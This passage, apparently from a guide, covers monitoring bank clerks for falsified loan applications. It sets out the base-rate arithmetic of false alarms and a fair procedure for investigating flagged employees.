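Stateful detection and payslip checks are easy to automate and stop the careless clerk quickly, but the careful clerk avoids both. The clustering test works best against someone like her, who never overstates more than necessary. If she overstates more to avoid clustering, she invents longer periods of employment, and an employer is more likely to contradict an extra three years than an extra five months.

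The clustering test and the audit are both less likely to catch her if she alters fewer files. If she alters one a month, the audit would take more than four years on average to catch her, even if the auditors recognised every altered file, and she would cost the bank about 900 euros a month until then. A bank may reasonably accept that loss.

### The false-alarm problem

Dishonest clerks are rare, so most of the people whom a monitor flags will be honest, even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose a larger bank has 2,000 staff who enter applications, and 2 of them are dishonest. Its monitor flags 90 percent of dishonest staff and 1 percent of honest staff. It then flags, on average,

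2 × 0.90 = 1.8 dishonest employees

1,998 × 0.01 = 20.0 honest employees

The monitor flags about 22 employees, of whom fewer than 2 are dishonest. The probability that a flagged employee is dishonest is therefore 1.8/21.8, or about 8 percent, even though the monitor correctly clears 99 percent of honest employees.

Repeating the check flags more honest employees. If the bank runs it every month and the results are independent, an honest employee has an 11 percent chance of being flagged at least once in a year, and about 227 honest employees will be flagged.

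Research on stateful detection reports false-alarm rates per query, so these can't be substituted for the 1 percent. If the rates measured on test images also held for loan forms, an honest clerk would set off the monitor seven or eight times in a year of 7,500 applications at 0.1 percent per query, or three times at 0.04 percent. Nearly every clerk at the bank would then have a flag within a year. The bank should therefore judge clerks by whether they have many more flags than colleagues with similar work.

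A lower false-alarm rate helps more than a higher detection rate. Raising detection from 90 to 100 percent finds 0.2 more dishonest employees on average. Cutting false alarms from 1 to 0.1 percent reduces the number of honest people flagged from 20 to 2, so nearly half of those flagged are dishonest.

Requiring two different checks to agree might do even better. If each flags 90 percent of dishonest employees and 1 percent of honest ones, and their errors are independent, both checks will flag an average of 1.6 dishonest employees and 0.2 honest ones. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest clerk in a poor district has many applicants near the cut-off, so she will resubmit more often and may also have more approvals just above it. Comparing her with clerks who have similar customers removes some of this overlap.

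### What to do with a flag

At 8 percent, a flag is only a reason to read some files. The bank shouldn't suspend the employee, tell her manager that she is a suspect or enter the flag in her personnel record. It should preserve the log entries and original documents straight away, in case they are needed later.

An investigator can then rule out the ordinary explanations:

- The clerk is new, or is training someone on her account.
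- Colleagues use her login.
- Her branch has unusual customers, or has just run a loan campaign.
- The bank changed the form, the cut-off or the model that month.

If none of these fits, the investigator should check the files most likely to be false. The clerk in the clustering example has 24 approvals just above the cut-off in a month, 12 of them altered. An auditor who draws five at random and recognises every altered file has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking five files for each of the 22 flagged employees takes about 28 hours, so the bank can tolerate the 20 false alarms as long as each takes only an hour or so of discreet reading.

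The auditor should not know which clerk is under suspicion. Someone who expects fraud will read an ambiguous entry as fraud, so the five files should be mixed with similar files from the clerk's colleagues. The auditor should call employers through the bank's usual verification process, without mentioning an investigation.

One wrong entry among five may be a mistake, and the investigator should compare it with the error rate in the files of the clerk's colleagues. Several wrong entries that all favour the customer and all move the score just past the cut-off are much harder to explain as mistakes. The investigator then passes the case to the people who handle fraud and employment law, and the clerk should see the specific files and have a chance to answer. She may be able to show that a customer lied to her, as applicants in Georgia's welfare system may have done to their interviewers.

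If the files are clean, the investigator closes the case and records the reason for the false alarm. After a year, the bank can count how many flags from each check led to a confirmed alteration, and change the threshold of any check that mostly raises false alarms. After a confirmed case, the auditors should also review the clerk's older files, because she probably submitted other altered applications before the one they found.
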